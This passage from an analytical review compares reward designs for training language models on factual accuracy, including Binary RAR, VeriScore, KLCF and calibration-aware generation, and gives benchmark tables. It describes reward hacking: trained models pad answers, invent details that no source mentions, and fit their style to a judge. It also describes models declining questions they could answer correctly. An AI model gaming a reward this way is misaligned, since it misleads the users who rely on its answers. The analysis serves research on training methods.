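| Score on AlpacaEval | 54.7 | 53.9 |
| Wrong answers on PopQA, "I don't know" allowed | 71.2% | 26.8% |
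| Right answers on PopQA, "I don't know" allowed | about 20% | about 18% |
| Right answers on PopQA, best guess required | 20.2% | 20.6% |

The VeriScore baseline came close on unsupported claims but lost far more on AlpacaEval.

The paper interprets the biography results as selective filtering, in which the model keeps claims it knows and drops those it is unsure of. The number of supported claims stayed near 8.6, which shows that the model kept the facts the checker could confirm. But the evaluation, unlike the training reward, counts a claim as wrong when the evidence neither supports nor contradicts it, and its judge was given only ten 100-word passages. Unsupported claims fell from 21.2 to 5.0 per biography, but nobody checked how many of the dropped claims were true.

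After training, a biography contains 13.6 claims, so at most 13.6 of them are true. Before training, it contained 8.8 supported claims and 21.2 unsupported ones. If more than 23% of the unsupported claims were true, the biographies now contain fewer true facts than before. In earlier audits, 10% of one checker's rejected claims were true and 35% of another's were, so a loss is plausible but not certain. If true facts were lost, the likely cause is that the penalties for contradicted claims taught the model that details are risky, so it included fewer of them, even those the sources don't mention.

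On PopQA, when the trained model could decline, it declined 55.2% of the questions and was right on 40.2% of the rest, or about 18% of all questions. The original model answered nearly everything and was right on about 20%. When the trained model had to guess, it was still right on 20.6%, so declining withheld roughly one in eight of the correct answers it could give. PopQA contains many obscure subjects, so some of the withheld answers were probably about them, but the paper doesn't report results by popularity.

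The model mostly declined questions it would otherwise have answered wrongly. The share of questions it declined rose by about 47 percentage points, while the share it answered correctly fell by only 2.4. Declining at random would have lowered the share of correct answers by about 10 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, correct answers fell from about 49% to 44% of the total, while wrong answers fell from 50.0% to 28.3%.

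The steady forced-answer score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team stopped training if a checkpoint fell by more than 10% on any benchmark of general ability, including forced-answer PopQA. If the model had started to forget a large share of these facts, the team would have ended the run before the loss grew.

Binary RAR gives "I don't know" a reward of 1, so declining never scores worse than answering. Under KnowRL's reward, declining was worthwhile only when the model's confidence was below two thirds. Under Binary RAR, only the KL penalty keeps the model answering questions where a source could contradict it. Where no source could, any answer also gets a 1, right or wrong, so the model has no incentive to decline. A model that followed these incentives exactly would say "I don't know" about a senator's birthplace but guess freely about a forgotten engineer's bridges if no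 source covered them. PopQA can't reveal this behaviour because all of its answers are in Wikidata.

### Costs of ignoring silence

The obvious drawback is that a model can invent facts about undocumented subjects without being penalised. If it makes up a whole career for someone no stored page mentions, every sampled version scores 1, so training does not discourage the invention.

A model that learns caution on other subjects may still invent fewer such claims. On WildHallucinations, where about half the subjects have no Wikipedia page, unsupported claims fell from 47.6% to 29.2%. But all of those subjects have some usable web pages, so the result doesn't extend to people with none.

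The team set its three-page minimum for training prompts because sparse evidence is often not enough to determine whether an answer is right. Dropping prompts with no relevant evidence loses little, since every answer to them would have received the same reward of 1. But the minimum also removes many subjects with one short article, like Brezovar's, for which a source can confirm some facts and not others. On these subjects, a support-based reward should do the most harm and a contradiction-based reward should show its main advantage. Neither the VeriScore baseline nor Binary RAR was trained on such prompts, so comparing them provides little evidence about the effect of coverage gaps.

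Outdated pages can do more harm than under a support-based reward. Suppose an answer about Finnish politics makes 20 true claims, and one of them names Alexander Stubb as president. If a stored page still names Sauli Niinistö, a precision reward counts that claim as unsupported and gives 19/20, while Binary RAR gives 0. A single mistake by the judge can also reduce the reward to 0. If the judge wrongly sees a contradiction in 1% of true claims, 26% of entirely correct 30-claim answers get a reward of 0. Such mistakes are likely to happen sometimes. In Saeed and Razniewski's study, a judge occasionally treated an omission as a contradiction despite explicit instructions not to.

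### Why not score the share of claims without contradictions?

A milder design would keep VeriScore's claim-by-claim method but reward the share of claims that the evidence doesn't contradict. Chen, Asai and colleagues tried this under the name "conflict-only VeriScore". They liked that irrelevant search results would affect all answers equally. But the model learned to add correct statements that had little to do with the question, and its AlpacaEval score fell.

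Padding raises the score here for the same reason as under Meta's reward. If an answer has ten claims, one of them contradicted, adding ten safe sentences raises its score from 0.9 to 0.95. Made-up details that no source mentions work as well as filler, because unmentioned claims score the same as supported ones. Under Binary RAR, the contradicted claim sets the whole answer's score to 0, however much padding is added.

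A binary reward isn't enough on its own, however. The team also tried a reward of 1 if VeriScore was at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and quality still fell. Asking the contradiction judge for a score from 0 to 10 instead of a yes or no also failed, because the model learned which styles of answer the judge scored higher. Only a binary reward based on a judgement of the whole answer avoided these problems.

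### Rewards based on what the model already knows

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* proposes a different approach, KLCF, which rewards a model by comparing its answers with the original model's own knowledge. The aim is for the model to state more of what that knowledge covers and less of what it doesn't. This appears to avoid coverage gaps, since a model's memory can contain facts that no encyclopedia does.

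To build the reward, the team at Baidu sampled eight answers to each training question from the untrained base model and extracted their claims. A checker looked up each claim in a copy of Wikipedia from July 2025 and labelled it "support", "refute" or "not enough info". The team removed duplicates and minor claims from the supported ones and used the rest as a checklist for the question. They used the supported and refuted claims together to train a small truthfulness model, which scores any claim from 0 to 1 without looking anything up. During reinforcement learning, the reward combines the share of the checklist that the answer covers correctly, how rarely the answer contradicts the items it covers, and the average truthfulness score of its claims.

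The paper calls the reward free of external knowledge, but the claims used to build it were selected by checking the base model's answers against Wikipedia. If the base model mentions Brezovar's footbridge in one of its eight answers, the checker finds no evidence about it, and the claim is left out of both the checklist and the truthfulness model's training data. A trained model that mentions the bridge gets no checklist credit, and the mention makes its answer longer, which matters because the reward includes a length penalty.

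Eight samples also leave out facts that the model rarely produces. A fact that the base model produces once in 200 answers has about a 4% chance of appearing in at least one of the eight, even if Wikipedia would confirm it.

The truthfulness model might rate the footbridge claim highly if it has learned to recognise claims that the base model is confident in, or low if it has learned what well-documented claims look like. It can't learn much about undocumented claims from its training data, because the team removed them.

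The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters. On LongWiki, a set of questions built from Wikipedia articles, recall rises with the number of supported claims in an answer, up to 32.

| Reward used in training | FActScore | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 46.8% | 0.661 | 0.435 |
| FActScore | 54.8% | 0.532 | 0.473 |
| KLCF, checklist only | 48.8% | 0.678 | 0.424 |
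| KLCF, truthfulness only | 69.6% | 0.369 | 0.724 |
| KLCF, both | 61.2% | 0.681 | 0.552 |

A reward based only on FActScore cut the model's recall on LongWiki by about a fifth, while the full KLCF reward slightly raised it. The paper says FActScore rewards consistently sacrifice recall, but on two other benchmarks recall rose slightly under the FActScore reward. Using only the truthfulness model as the reward made answers much more precise but cut recall by almost half, so without the checklist the model became very cautious.

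These scores show that KLCF helps a model state more of the documented facts it knows, but not what happened to its undocumented ones.

The paper's limitations section acknowledges part of this, noting that the checklist depends on a static source and that the truthfulness model uses Wikipedia to correct the base model's errors. Using Wikipedia this way helps when the base model is wrong, but not when it is right and Wikipedia doesn't cover the claim. KLCF's real advantage is speed. Its reward took 127 seconds per training step to compute, compared with 1,056 for FActScore. KLCF also needed about 20 hours of preparation, which the team could reuse for other runs.

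### A rerun finds little difference

If it matters whether a reward penalises claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts, models trained with Binary RAR should differ clearly from models trained with VeriScore. *Only Say What You Know* trained five models with each reward, as baselines for its own method, calibration-aware generation. It scored their answers on five benchmarks using VeriScore, with GPT-5 running the checks. For each of the five models, the combined score for precision and recall differed by at most 0.7 points between the two rewards.

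| Average over five benchmarks | Before | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR | Calibration-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, precision | 60.2 | 60.3 | 62.7 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, recall | 79.4 | 78.0 | 76.2 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, precision | 62.9 | 63.0 | 62.6 | 70.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recall | 67.7 | 80.6 | 81.0 | 79.0 |

The calibration-aware column is for the version trained only on rewritten answers, without the further training from a larger model that the study gave its smaller models.

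These results conflict with those of Chen, Asai and colleagues. In their biography test, the share of Qwen3-8B's claims that were unsupported fell from 76.2% to 45.8%. In the rerun, the model's precision on biographies fell slightly, from 30.7% to 29.6%. The two teams used different checkers, and small changes in the strength of the KL penalty can greatly affect results with this reward. The rerun also came from a team with a competing method. It is therefore weak evidence that Binary RAR doesn't work, but it does show that the published gains depend on details of the set-up.

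Llama's rise in recall is odd, because Binary RAR gives no extra reward for adding a claim. The team first had to train the Llama models to write out their reasoning before answering, which may explain part of the rise under both rewards.

Like the support-based rewards, the study's own method doesn't distinguish true claims that lack evidence from false ones. It splits the model's reasoning into steps and uses VeriScore to compute the share of supported claims in each. It labels steps above a threshold, typically 0.4, "reliable" and the other steps with checkable content "unreliable". GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer so that it rests only on reliable steps, and the model trains on the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answer.

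Whether the footbridge stays in the answer depends on how the model divides its reasoning into steps. A step about the footbridge alone would score 0, and the model would learn to call a correct memory unreliable. If the step also listed the four documented facts about Brezovar, it would score 0.8, and the model could keep the footbridge.

According to an appendix, the threshold is close to optimal if a step's score is always within ε of *p*, the true probability that the step is correct. A wrong decision then loses at most (*u*₁ + *u*₂)ε in value, where *u*₁ is the benefit of including a correct step and *u*₂ the harm of including a wrong one. For a step with a single claim, coverage *c* lowers the average score from *p* to *pc*, an error of *p*(1 − *c*). With *p* = 0.9, *c* = 0.3 and *u*₁ = *u*₂ = 1, the error is 0.63 and the guarantee allows a loss of 1.26. A correct step is worth only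 1, so the guarantee is not useful for poorly covered topics.

### Which of these removes the gap?

The designs give different results on the Brezovar example. The table compares how each treats the true footbridge claim and the false opera house claim when no available source mentions either.

| Design | True footbridge | Invented opera house |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore reward | Usually lowers the reward | Usually lowers the reward |
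| Conflict-only VeriScore | Raises the reward if another claim is contradicted | Same |
| Binary RAR | No effect | No effect |
| KLCF | No checklist credit, unknown truthfulness score | No checklist credit, unknown truthfulness score |
| Calibration-aware generation | "Unreliable" if it stands alone in a step | Same |

Binary RAR is the only one of these designs that removes the penalty for a missing source without rewarding padding. It does this by not judging such claims, so it penalises neither the footbridge nor the opera house. CorVer penalises both because it deducts for zero counts.

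KLCF and calibration-aware generation move the gap to an earlier stage, when developers prepare the training data. They still use Wikipedia or a search engine to determine which claims count, and whatever that source omits affects the resulting checklist, truthfulness model or reliability labels. The gap is then harder to notice, since nobody sees a rejected claim during training, but easier to repair, because a team that checks each claim once can search more slowly and widely than one that checks thousands of answers at every step.

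KLCF is also the only design that might distinguish the footbridge claim from the opera house claim, if its truthfulness model has learned to detect the base model's confidence in a claim. This would help with undocumented facts only if the signal carried over from claims that Wikipedia confirms or contradicts to claims that it doesn't mention, and the paper doesn't test this.
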